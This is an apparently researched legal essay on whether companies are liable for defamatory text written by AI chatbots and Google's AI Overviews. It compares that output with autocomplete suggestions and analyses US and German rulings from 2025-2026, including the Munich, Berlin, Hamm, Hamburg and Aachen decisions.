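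Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call one part of the ruling unprecedented. The court went beyond saying that Meta might have contributed to the ads and accepted that material generated with Meta's tools could be Meta's own creation. That reasoning would apply more strongly to the invented conviction, because the fraudsters chose what to advertise, whereas nobody asked Google's model to accuse Marrask of anything.

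*Bouck* is still a weak precedent. The judge had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the decision does not bind other courts. In June 2026 the same court dismissed the case for another reason, that federal securities law displaced the investors' claims (Goldman, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026). In a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, a judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not alleged that it co-created the ads (Eslinger, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*, 2026). The two results are consistent because immunity depended on whether Meta had allegedly helped to make the ads or only delivered them.

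Some plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. The law firm Quinn Emanuel noted in April 2026 that such claims sometimes get past the immunity, while claims that treat a service as a publisher still meet strong resistance. This approach would help Marrask little, because publication is an element of defamation. He needs to show that the words were Google's own. Even then, he would still have to argue the rest of his case, including fault and harm, which are also the issues in suits like those of the radio host Mark Walters and the activist Robby Starbuck.

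An appeals court may take a long time to settle the question. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company denied Section 230 immunity cannot appeal immediately. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that services will first have to go through long and expensive lawsuits. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes the same criticism. Kozinski had written in 2008 that the immunity should spare websites the cost of litigation as well as liability. The ruling gives AI companies sued in California more reason to settle after losing on immunity, and a settlement leaves no appeal in which higher judges could decide whether a model's sentences are its operator's own.

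## How far does a chatbot's answer resemble an autocomplete suggestion?

In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson for beginners, Bergstrom and West write, "Fundamentally, large language models are autocomplete systems." That is a fair description of how the text is generated, but judges in the autocomplete cases spent little time on prediction itself. They asked who had put the name and the damaging word together, how readers would understand the pair, and what the company could have done about it.

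Cetrola, Gray and Boichak (2025), in *From autocomplete to ChatGPT*, review three defamation cases against Google, from Australia, Hong Kong and Germany, and argue that they offer valuable lessons for governing language models. They are partly concerned with Google's "epistemic responsibility", its responsibility as a company whose systems shape what the public knows. That is broader than defamation law, which requires a claimant and a statement. The German ruling is the strongest legal authority of the three, because the Hong Kong and Australian cases did not clearly settle whether a suggestion is defamatory.

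| Feature | Autocomplete suggestion | Chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the words | Mostly queries that people typed | Composed by the model, sometimes from retrieved pages |
| Who joined the name to the crime | Often an earlier user, though the software chose to show it | Often the model, unless a page or the prompt had already done so |
| Question or assertion | Disputed | Usually an assertion |
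| The user's contribution | Part of a query, often just a name | Anything from a name to the whole accusation |
| Whether others see the same text | Many do, with differences by place and time | Others may get the same claim in other words, or not at all |
| Somebody else to sue | Rarely | The author of a cited page, if it contains the accusation |
| Checking and blocking | The operator can list and block phrases | The operator has to recognize a claim however the model words it |

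### Who put the words together?

In *Large Libel Models*, an American law journal article, Volokh (2023) argues that AI companies can be liable for defamatory text their programs write. In a draft excerpt, *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, he says that some forms of autocomplete essentially quote what users have typed, while a chatbot can produce an accusation from text that contains none. He also thinks people recognize a defamatory blog post found through Google as the blogger's, but judge a chatbot's answer by the reputation of the program.

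Volokh's first point separates chatbots from autocomplete better than his second, because an autocomplete suggestion also lacks a blogger's name, and it appears in Google's own search box.

Autocomplete suggestions depend on the search engine as well as on what people search for. Ashby, in *Can a Search Engine … [Be Held Liable for Defamation]?*, describes them as "unique publications" that the search engine makes without any person's direct knowledge or approval. A Paris court noticed in 2010 that Yahoo's suggestions for a man's name were completely different from another search engine's, according to Karapapa and Borghi's *Search engine liability for autocomplete suggestions* (2015). If both companies had only reported what the public was searching for, their lists should have overlapped more. Search activity can also be manipulated. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete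 still suggests slander and disinformation* reports that some firms pay online workers to search for chosen terms, which pushes unwelcome suggestions down the list.

Karapapa and Borghi doubted that a search engine "owns" its suggestions, because these come from processing users' searches and are not "independent and autonomous outputs" of the algorithm. They were discussing whether American free speech law protects suggestions, but their reasoning is awkward for AI companies. A criminal conviction invented by a model is about as independent of users' searches as an output can be, which suggests that the company does own it. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh would give a chatbot's output the same constitutional protection as the *New York Times* and hold its operator to a newspaper's standards of liability.

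Some AI errors are closer to autocomplete. *Defamation in the AI Age*, a survey by the law firm Haynes Boone, covers a suit against Microsoft by a man named Battle, who alleged that Bing had combined information about him and a convicted terrorist with a similar name. The conviction was real and others had written about it, but the software added the false connection to Battle. R.S. complained about the same kind of false connection in Germany.

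### The same accusation twice

Suppose that Tobin Marrask has no criminal record. One prospective customer types his name into a search engine and sees "tobin marrask fraud". Another asks a chatbot who he is and reads:

"Tobin Marrask is a financial trainer who pleaded guilty to fraud in 2019 after taking deposits for courses that never ran. The court gave him a suspended sentence. 'He never intended to teach anyone,' a former student told reporters."

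The answer links to two pages, a review by a customer whose course was cancelled and a news report about a different trainer's conviction. The former student does not exist. This closely resembles an incident in March 2023. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT told Volokh that a public figure, R.R., had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and it supported the claim with an invented Reuters quote.

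Marrask will find it much easier to prove what the paragraph means. A suggestion's meaning can depend on the kind of claimant it names. In a May 2013 order that Karapapa and Borghi describe, the Milan court held that "sect" beside a private person's name did not immediately convey a definite idea, but that beside a foundation's name it conveyed that the foundation was a sect. The chatbot's paragraph leaves no room for such distinctions because it states that Marrask committed the fraud and admitted it. It also gives his profession, so the company can't easily argue that it might be about another Tobin Marrask.

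Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* sets out the company's remaining argument about meaning, which is that nobody should assume a chatbot's output is true. Guidance on using AI recommends verifying its output, OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may get facts about people wrong, and users agree to take responsibility for what they publish. Volokh answers that a newspaper could not call someone a child molester and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. Users also cannot waive the rights of the person they asked about, because that person was not a party to the agreement.

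A French autocomplete case shows why companies might want a warning. In October 2013 a Paris court found Google negligent over suggestions that included *escroc* (crook). According to Karapapa and Borghi, the court objected that Google described its automated searches as *pertinente* (relevant) without telling users how flawed they could be. A warning would have answered that criticism. It would help less with a chatbot's paragraph that gives a year, a guilty plea and two links, because those details make readers more likely to believe it.

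Falsity also becomes easier to prove, because a guilty plea in 2019 is a specific event and court records can show that it never took place. Such a specific claim also strengthens Marrask's position once he complains. Volokh argues that a company that learns its program is inventing quotations, and lets it continue, has the knowledge or recklessness that American law requires in a public figure's case. Volokh would not make the company investigate a genuine dispute about what a credible source had reported. Marrask's complaint is simpler, since anyone who opens the two links can see that neither page says he was convicted.

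A company's fault before it receives a complaint is about as hard to prove as it was with autocomplete. The claimant may argue that the company designed the system carelessly, but this argument depends on what precautions were available.

Proving who read the accusation is harder with a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask about Marrask and one answer in ten includes the conviction, so that about 100 people read some version of it. If he asks the same question ten times himself, and each answer is independent of the last, the chance that he never sees the accusation is

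0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about one in three. The suggestion would probably have appeared as soon as he typed his own name. Karapapa and Borghi observe that only the search engine knows how many people have typed a given search. In the same way, Marrask would need the chatbot operator's records to find those 100 readers, if the operator has kept them.

Defamation law doesn't require a large audience. In *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, Volokh points out that a letter to one person or a remark on the telephone has always been enough, so it does not matter that chatbot answers are private and differ in wording. Audience size matters more when the claimant has to show harm. The radio host Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because the one journalist who saw the false claim about him knew it was untrue, as The Daily Record (2025) reports. Google has argued similarly against Robby Starbuck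 that no identifiable audience relied on its chatbot's output, according to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*. A business may find it easier to show harm if customers tell it why they left. Wolf River Electric alleges a wave of cancellations after false AI-generated statements about it, according to The Daily Upside (2025).

Marrask also has nobody else to sue over the conviction. Volokh argues against immunity for the AI company because it would leave the victim with no remedy against anyone. Most claimants in autocomplete cases also had nobody else to sue, but some other person had typed the words that accused them.

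### How much did the user ask for?

Autocomplete users usually contribute very little to the accusation in a suggestion. The legal scholar Michael Smith, whom Cheung cites, distinguishes a "search-in-progress" from a completed search and argues that Google materially contributes only to the first. The distinction makes sense for search because a person who completes a query has chosen all its words. Taken literally, it would also help chatbot operators, since the user finishes typing the question before the model answers, but that user hasn't chosen all the words of an accusation in the answer.

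Other prompts already assume wrongdoing. In a Jotwell review of Volokh's article, the Harvard tort scholar John Goldberg imagines someone asking a chatbot which crimes a certain professor has been convicted of. If the model replies with invented offences, it has added everything that makes the user's general suspicion believable. That suspicion might reduce the harm, since the user already thought badly of the professor, but it is a poor reason to treat the list as the user's own. It would be different if the user had asked for a short story in which the professor goes to prison, because the user would know that the answer was fiction.

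The user's persistence can matter too. According to Tedone's *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (2026), the journalist in Walters' case had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real legal complaint, and it produced the embezzlement story only after several unsuccessful attempts. A company can reasonably say that most people would have stopped earlier, which is relevant to how many others are likely to see the claim and how much they would trust it. The journalist's persistence has less bearing on who composed the claim, because he hadn't asked for an accusation against Walters.

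Courts in autocomplete cases could mostly ignore differences in what each user saw, because everyone who typed a name got much the same list. They will need the whole conversation to judge a chatbot's answer, since a screenshot of the last answer may be misleading.

### If one word is enough, is a paragraph?

R.S. persuaded the BGH that an autocomplete suggestion of his name followed by a single word made a statement, and that Google itself had made it. It would be strange if a company were liable for suggesting the word "fraud" after a person's name but not for generating a paragraph that describes the alleged fraud. Goldberg is persuaded by Volokh's similar conclusion that providers of language models are "substantially more vulnerable" to defamation claims than traditional platforms such as Google (*Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*).

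The rulings in Google's favor are harder to extend to a chatbot's answer. Karapapa and Borghi knew of more than 25 autocomplete cases in over ten jurisdictions and found no settled trend. They found that European courts that ruled against Google tended to ask what users expect from a suggestion, while those that ruled for it tended to say that suggestions merely facilitate a search. In February 2013, for example, France's Cour de cassation rejected the claim of the man whose name had brought up "rapist". It accepted that the phrases were defamatory if read literally, but said that judges had to consider their function, which was to help people reach websites on the subject.

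That reasoning assumes that people go on to visit the websites. A chatbot gives what Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) calls a "one-right-answer" response, and many users will have no reason to look further. AI companies have their own version of the facilitation argument, which is that an AI answer is a useful, tentative start to the user's own research. In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh says this may be the best argument for immunity. It fits a careful journalist, but a customer deciding whether to pay Marrask a deposit will probably do no more research after reading "pleaded guilty".

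Another French argument applies to chatbots better than it should. The Cour de cassation called autocomplete's results "random" when it held that Google could not have meant to insult Lyonnaise de Garantie. That word describes a chatbot, which usually picks its next word partly by chance, better than it described a list of popular searches. A French court that followed this reasoning could find that a language model never insults anybody, however explicit its sentences. The argument would still be of little use where liability doesn't depend on intention.

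The comparison with R.S. helps claimants on what the words mean and whose they are, but the BGH imposed no duty to check until he complained. A chatbot operator can repeat Google's point that checking everything in advance is impractical. Cheung saw a similar problem in the common law, where treating Google as a primary publisher would have forced it to switch autocomplete off. The BGH's other reason was that users' searches contribute to a damaging suggestion. That reason is much weaker for a chatbot, which can accuse Marrask of fraud even if nobody has ever connected him with it. A court that weighed both reasons could accept that the paragraph is the company's own and still disagree with the BGH about when the duty to check begins.

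### What if every answer is different?

The main practical objection to applying the autocomplete rulings to chatbots is that autocomplete suggestions repeat and can be listed, while a chatbot's possible answers can't all be written out. If the search box shows four suggestions at a time, an engineer who typed Marrask's name, and then his name followed by each letter of the alphabet, would see at most 108 phrases in 27 lists. That check would have caught the suggestion that kept returning under the letter "b" in the Cologne case of November 2014. Blocking the phrase "pleaded guilty to fraud" in a chatbot's answers about Marrask would still let through "admitted swindling his students".

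It is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Suppose the operator changes something and Marrask then gets 20 clean answers in a row. If the model still made the accusation in one answer in ten, he would have about a 12% chance of that result. If it still made the accusation in one answer in a hundred, the chance would be about 82%, and out of 1,000 users a month, about ten would still read that he had been convicted.

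This is a serious difficulty for anyone drafting or enforcing a court order, but it doesn't show that the words are somebody else's. Courts can forbid a claim instead of a phrase. The Munich injunction of 2026 requires Google to prevent comparable false claims about the publishers, according to a summary quoted in London Freelance Branch's *Google is liable as publisher of ‘AI’ output*. Volokh concedes that any filter would block some harmless mentions of a person and miss some reworded accusations. He would still require the company to take reasonable steps, and if it says that none exist, to prove it. Putting the burden of proof on the company seems right, because the claimant can't test what the company's software can do.

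Variation in a chatbot's answers is a stronger objection to making liability wait for a complaint, because that rule works only if the injured person finds out. R.S. discovered the suggestions about himself because they appeared when people typed his name. Marrask could ask a chatbot about himself every month, receive harmless answers and never learn why customers had stopped booking. This unpredictability, which companies have cited as a reason for leniency, gives reason to doubt that the BGH's compromise would protect Marrask as well as it protected R.S.

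Karapapa and Borghi thought that private individuals in Europe would often do better under data protection law. The right to be forgotten, which the EU's Court of Justice recognized in *Google Spain* (2014), can cover search results that are true and have done the person no harm. They reasoned that the right must also apply to suggestions, since a suggestion can lead users straight back to a page that Google has delinked from the person's name. In 2010, a French court had already ordered Google to stop linking a woman's name to an adult film she had appeared in when young. In 2014, a Dutch court refused a similar request from a man sentenced for attempted murder because it thought the public interest in the information prevailed.

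The same reasoning could cover a chatbot's answer, which also gathers information about a named person into a profile. Marrask's case would be stronger than the Dutch claimant's, because the public has no comparable interest in a conviction that never happened. He would not have to prove that the paragraph was defamatory or that anyone at the company was at fault. The remedy fits a search engine better, though, because Google can cut the link between a name and a page, while a language model may have no stored statement about the invented conviction to erase.

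## Have German courts applied the autocomplete ruling to AI-written answers?

Between September 2025 and September 2026, at least six German courts ruled on text written by a language model. Courts in Munich and Hamm directly discussed the BGH's 2013 autocomplete ruling, and neither let the defendant rely on it to avoid liability. Every claimant who relied on the personality right won at least an interim injunction. Google won in Frankfurt and Berlin, where the claimants relied on competition and trademark law.

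| Court and date | Text at issue | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | AI Overview about a surgical procedure | Competition law (market power) | Win for Google |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Post by the chatbot Grok | Personality right | Interim injunction against xAI |
| Hamm (appeal court), 12 May 2026 | Chatbot on a clinic's website | Unfair competition law | Win for a consumer association |
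| Munich, 28 May 2026 | AI Overviews about two publishers | Personality right | Interim injunction against Google |
| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | AI Overviews and AI Mode answers about perfumes | Trademark and unfair competition law | Win for Google |
| Aachen, 24 September 2026 | AI Mode answers about a doctor | Personality right | Interim injunction against Google |

### The overviews about two Munich publishers

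The most detailed reasoning is in LG München I (2026), case number 26 O 869/26. One claimant is a publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other belongs to it and publishes books and magazines about technology and history. On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and *Betrugsmasche* (scam), the word that Google's own autocomplete suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". The marketing news site PPC Land translates the opening as "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices" in *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. A search six days later produced a differently worded overview that also began with "Yes".

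Together, the overviews accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanding payment from people who had already paid, and changing names and web addresses so that nobody could trace them. One overview added that the publishing house billed people for "Premium Gold" packages based on phone calls that never took place. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another business and did not mention the publishers.

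The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and also sent the letter by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The overviews later changed, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

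In court, Google described itself as a search engine that automatically displays other people's information. On that view, it was at most an indirect interferer (someone who contributes to another's infringement) and had no duty to act until it was notified of an obvious violation. Google said the complaints had not shown an obvious violation, because it could not know whether the publishers had links to the other firms. It also submitted customer reviews and forum posts complaining about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and poor service.

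### Whose statement is an AI Overview?

The court held that Google was a direct interferer. Under BGH case law, a search engine operator becomes one if it adopts other people's content as its own. Judges decide this from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user and should be cautious about finding that a company has adopted such content.

The Munich judges first noted that a results page lists links and short extracts, while the overviews answered the query in new wording. The "Yes" was followed by a summary, a list of the typical features of the alleged scam and a section on what readers could do about it. None of the linked pages had this structure. The judges attributed the results to Google because it had chosen to offer the AI and only it could influence the underlying algorithms.

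They gave more weight to the lack of a source for some of the claims. No linked page connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of frequently changing their names. The law firm's warning concerned somebody else, so it could hardly have appeared as the leading source if Google had only been displaying search results.

The argument based on wording and structure applies much more widely than the one based on invented claims. Invented claims are errors that Google can try to reduce. But every AI Overview has its own wording and structure, so if those are enough to make Google responsible, it is also responsible for an accurate summary of a false web page. The judges came close to saying so. Some of the accusations, such as the one that the publishers ignored written enquiries, might have come from customer reviews. The court held that Google had adopted them anyway, because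 it had used the reviews to produce statements that did not appear in the reviews in those words.

In the American example of Tobin Marrask, it was unclear whether a model's paraphrase of a customer's review counted as the customer's statement or Google's. Under the Munich court's reasoning, it would be Google's. Google would then have to prove the review true, because German courts put the burden of proof on whoever makes a damaging factual claim about someone else. The judges did not accept anonymous reviews as sufficient evidence. A company that summarises complaints about a trader would therefore risk liability for every complaint it could not verify.

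Google also argued that readers could check the sources linked beside the text and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because some people read only the front page, and to short teasers on websites. The overviews were complete in themselves and contained no warning that they might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The court added that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to check all its sources. In 2011, the Milan court similarly gave no weight to the harmless pages behind the suggestion *truffa*.

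### Why the 2013 ruling did not help Google

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the BGH had previously treated both search engines and autocomplete as indirect infringers. That describes the BGH's 2018 ruling on ordinary search results, but not its autocomplete ruling, which held that the suggestions were Google's own content and that Google had to check them only after learning of a possible infringement. The Munich judges therefore had to explain why an operator should have less protection for an AI overview than for an autocomplete suggestion, when both were its own content.

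They distinguished an answer from a question. The publishers were complaining about a text that weighed the search results and formulated "its own answer (not question)", not about the query or the suggested word *Betrugsmasche*. This distinction resembles Christian Gomille's theory that a suggestion is a question in shortened form. The theory fits these facts unusually well because Google's autocomplete had suggested the question of whether the shop was a scam, and its overview answered that it was.

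The distinction explains only why an overview is more damaging. The court reasoned that its operator should have to check it sooner because Google could do so easily. In 2018 the BGH had excused search engines from checking results in advance partly because they usually have no contact with the people who wrote the pages. Google could check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it was based on, if necessary by automated means.

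Comparing the overview with its sources would have exposed the error here, since the cited article was about another business. Google could not have done this with the autocomplete suggestion "R.S. Scientology", which had no source page. But the comparison only shows whether the model has added something. It would not show that a customer had lied in a review, although the court's reasoning about adoption seems to make Google responsible for that too.

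The judges also thought AI Overviews were less important than search engines. The BGH had protected search engines in 2018 because nobody could find anything in the mass of material online without them. The Munich court said that lists of links already solve this problem, and that Overviews may be convenient but people can use the internet without them.

This argument separates overviews from search results but not from autocomplete. Nobody needs autocomplete to use the internet either, yet the BGH did not make Google check suggestions in advance. Google's lack of evidence gave the Munich judges a better answer. Its lawyers claimed at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but they submitted nothing to support this. An appeal court might take that claim more seriously if Google brought figures.

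The court's strongest argument was that some people would otherwise have no remedy. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because those websites had never accused them of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious infringements, it could also leave up any false claim that took some investigation to disprove, and nobody would be answerable for it.

The 2018 search ruling limited liability to obvious infringements. The Munich judgment at one point attributes the same limit to the autocomplete decision, but its own summary of that decision mentions only knowledge of a possible infringement. The court's objection is therefore much stronger against treating an AI overview like a search result than against treating it like an autocomplete suggestion. In the autocomplete case, R.S. had nobody else to sue either, but the BGH's rule gave him a remedy once he had complained.

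### What the Munich court left open about notice

A direct interferer is normally liable for an infringement even before anyone complains. Yet the Munich judges said that a duty to check an overview's content might arise only after someone had pointed out that it might be unlawful. They did not decide the point, because it was undisputed that the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form, and Google had still not compared the text with its sources.

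The judgment supports liability without notice less strongly than its label of "direct interferer" suggests. Google would probably have lost under the 2013 rule as well, because a similar overview appeared eight days after the first complaint. The court did refuse to limit liability to obvious infringements. A company that receives a plausible complaint about an overview must therefore check the sources itself rather than wait for the complainant to prove the case.

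The direct-interferer label could matter more when a company reacts quickly. R.S. had lost the *Betrug* half of his case because Google removed that suggestion promptly. In Munich, Google argued that its software had since changed the overviews and that there was no longer any risk of repetition. The judges disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims returned, which is the usual way to remove that risk in German law. Google also said it could not rule out that the algorithms would produce the claims again.

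Google could not rely on European legislation either. The EU's Digital Services Act, which replaced the older rules on hosting, protects companies that store material for others, but the court held that Google had done more than store material. Even when that protection applies, the act lets national courts order a company to stop an infringement. The EU's AI Act did not displace German law, because it at most lets people complain to a supervisory authority, and it leaves their other remedies intact.

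### Google's statement, but nobody's opinion

The Munich court classified several of the accusations as opinions. The statement that a publisher is "known for dubious business practices" contains a fact, that many people have heard of such practices, but the judges considered it mainly a value judgment. German constitutional law strongly protects opinions, even unfair or baseless ones, so this classification could have helped Google.

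It did not, mainly because the opinion rested on a false connection with other firms. The judges accepted an affidavit that no connection existed, and Google had no evidence to the contrary. Customers had complained about service and deliveries, but not about unknowingly taking out subscriptions. The judges also thought Google had little interest of its own in expressing the opinion, because an algorithm had produced it and it was nobody's conviction. They saw the overview mainly as a commercial activity and only secondarily, if at all, as a contribution to public debate.

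So the court treated the overview as Google's statement when deciding liability, but hardly as Google's opinion when considering free speech. These positions are compatible if liability depends on control over the software and opinions are protected for the sake of the people who hold them. Google had won the *escroc* case in France because there was no human speaker, but in Munich this weakened its defence. The Munich court also gave no separate weight at this stage to what readers might gain from critical summaries of businesses, which an appeal court could consider more closely.

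Two parts of the publishers' claim failed. The first concerned a statement that they worked with a debt collection company. The judges did not think this damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers' affidavit did not address it. The second concerned an accusation that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained this accusation, and although readers might draw that conclusion, the court would not forbid an opinion they formed themselves. It said that a hidden assertion can be unlawful only if it is factual and the reader cannot avoid inferring it. Gomille had accused the BGH of ignoring this limit when it found a statement in a name followed by one word.

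Google had to pay 80% of the court costs, and each publisher 10%. The court imposed no fine, and Google would face one only if it breached the order. The judges refused to restrict the injunction to Germany.

### Did the Berlin court contradict Munich?

Four days later, a court in Berlin described the same product differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), 52 O 62/26 eV, a company in a perfume and cosmetics group objected to overviews and AI Mode answers about *Duftzwillinge* (scent twins), which imitate branded perfumes. When users asked for imitations of a particular perfume, Google's AI named suppliers and linked to their websites. For some searches, ads for the branded perfumes and their imitations appeared above the overview.

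The company sought an EU-wide ban. The court said it could have ruled only on conduct in Germany, and rejected the claim in full. EU trademark law lets an owner stop other businesses from using a mark. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "use" narrowly, requiring a business to actively use the mark in its own commercial communication and to control that use. Under this test, the Court of Justice held in 2010 that Google did not itself use trademarks when it let advertisers choose them as keywords.

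The Berlin judges saw AI Overviews as another format for search results. They thought a reasonably attentive user understands that the AI summarizes other people's pages and does not expect Google to create content. In their view, Google had no decisive influence on what the text said, because that depended on which published information matched the query. They also saw no sign that Google favored its advertising customers when selecting sources.

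The claim under unfair competition law failed because the perfume seller and Google, as a search engine operator, were not competitors. Sellers of imitations might benefit from the answers, but Google received no payment for the links in them and took no part in the sales.

Trademark law is enough to explain the Berlin result. A magazine could write about perfume imitations in its own words without using the trademarks to sell anything, and the court could likewise have treated the overviews as Google's own text and still dismissed the case. The facts also differed, because the websites that Google summarised did compare their perfumes with the branded ones, whereas nobody had connected the Munich publishers with the other firms until Google's AI did.

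The Berlin judges relied on more than the narrow meaning of "use". They also found that Google had not adopted the content or visibly taken responsibility for it. The Munich judges applied the same test and reached the opposite result. The law firm SKW Schwarz, in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), considers the core question essentially the same in both cases: when must a platform treat an AI feature's output as its own statement? The courts disagreed on that question.

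The courts disagreed partly about what control means. The Munich court found that Google controlled the content because only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that it lacked control because it did not determine what any particular answer would say. Both descriptions of Google's role are accurate. Courts had divided the same way over autocomplete: the first Milan court looked at who had designed the system, and the Beijing appeal court looked at who had created the phrase.

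The Berlin judges wrote that the answer depends *exclusively* on information that third parties have published, which cannot be true of a claim that the model made up. They also thought that users would recognize the text as a summary even if it did not expressly refer to its sources. If so, readers of the Munich overview would have assumed that some website had called the publishers a scam, and the publishers would have found no such website to sue. Neither judgment cites a survey or other evidence of how people understand these texts.

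The Berlin ruling gives no guidance on what Google must do after a complaint. The perfume company had sent a warning letter, but it sued to stop the AI from naming the trademarks whatever the source, and it expressly told the court that its case was not about whether Google had wrongly failed to act on what it knew.

### A surgical procedure and a question of market power

The Frankfurt case, number 2-06 O 271/25, also depended on business law. Plastic surgeons applied for an interim injunction over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the court dismissed the application because the summary was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole.

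The surgeons based their claim on Google's dominance in search, not on any accusation against them in the overview. A dominant company must not unfairly obstruct other businesses. People who get their answer from Google's summary may never visit a doctor's website. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the court accepted that AI errors could amount to unfair obstruction under certain conditions.

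This gives a business another way to challenge a false overview, even one that doesn't name it. The court found no error, so it did not have to say how serious one must be. The approach works only against a company with market power. An operator whose chatbot has few users could therefore publish the same false sentence without breaking this rule.

### How Hamm tested a chatbot against the 2013 ruling

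The Hamm appeal court considered what would happen if it did apply the autocomplete decision. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments and had put a chatbot on its website to answer questions and arrange appointments. Its managing directors are doctors known in the media as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On 3 April 2025, a user asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot said yes. Neither has that qualification. In answer to further questions, it said they held two specialist titles that do not exist.

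A consumer association complained a week later. Aesthetify immediately switched the chatbot off, then had an instruction added to make it answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt* (medical specialist), and a filter to remove the word from its replies. But the company refused to sign a penalty undertaking or pay €260 towards the association's costs, so the association sued.

Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's note on the case (4 UKl 3/25), reports that the court treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own conduct. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the company's website contained no false information about the directors, but the judges did not think this mattered. They compared the chatbot to an online contract generator that the BGH had considered in 2021. The generator also produced text without a human decision in the individual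 case, and the BGH still attributed the result to the business that offered it. Aesthetify had decided to use the chatbot and could set limits on what it did.

Aesthetify also cited the 2013 autocomplete ruling. The Hamm judges said the ruling concerned the liability of interferers, a category the BGH no longer uses for unfair competition. They added that the company would have lost even if the ruling applied. Like Google's autocomplete, the chatbot processed users' queries in the company's own program and produced results for which the company was responsible. Under the 2013 test, liability then depended on whether Aesthetify could have prevented the false answers and could reasonably be expected to do so.

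The judges thought the business could have prevented the false answer before the chatbot went online. People considering cosmetic surgery want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and mistakes about health can have serious consequences. The judges reasoned that a careful business would have expected the question and recognized that the chatbot might invent an answer. They took the speed of the repair as proof that prevention was easy.

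This part of the judgment was not necessary to the result, but it shows how adaptable the autocomplete ruling is. The Hamm court applied the same test that had let Google wait for a complaint, and found that Aesthetify should have acted before receiving one. The two outcomes are consistent because a clinic can predict what patients will ask about its two directors, but Google can't do the same for everyone whose name people might type. Google's prompt removal of *Betrug* had helped it against R.S., whereas the Hamm court treated Aesthetify's equally prompt repair as evidence that it should have acted earlier.

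The court left open whether a company is also liable for errors that a user provokes with a leading question. It rejected the argument that people know chatbots make mistakes. Relying on their own assessment, the judges reasoned that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot if it had expected customers to disbelieve it.

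### Grok's public post

In Hamburg the defendant was xAI, whose chatbot Grok replies to users from its own account on the social network X. On 6 August 2025 Grok posted a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on government money. It included Campact, which runs political campaigns, and wrote that a high share of Campact's funding came from the federal government. Campact said it received no state money, directly or indirectly.

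LG Hamburg granted an interim injunction against xAI on 23 September 2025 (case number 324 O 461/25). The judges thought the false claim was damaging in its context, so xAI had to show that it was true. The company had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing on this point. heise online's *LG Hamburg* notes that Campact does not have the tax-privileged status that German law grants to many associations.

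The court discussed the post's AI authorship in only a few sentences. It saw no reason to think users would discount the claim, especially since Grok described its statements as based on facts. xAI had at least adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on its account.

The decision does not mention autocomplete, and the judges did not ask whether xAI had received a complaint before the proceedings. Their reasoning is easiest to accept for a public post, which anyone can read and which stays online under the account's name. It would need more support in a case about a chatbot answer that only the user sees. The order is short partly because xAI contested little.

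### Two professors and one conviction

In September 2026 a court in Aachen extended the Munich reasoning to AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case, 8 O 268/26. The claimant was a doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until the end of June. On 28 August a colleague told him what AI Mode displayed when someone searched for his name with *Freistellung* (release from duties). The answer was that his employer had released him, that a court had convicted him of a crime and that he had been involved in several employment cases. All of this concerned another former professor.

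The doctor wrote to Google the same day, explained the mistake and asked it to delete the text. Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also had no effect, and searches with other terms produced similar answers. On 24 September the court prohibited three versions of the text. The doctor had sworn an affidavit that the claims were false, and the judges themselves knew that the criminal case had been against somebody else.

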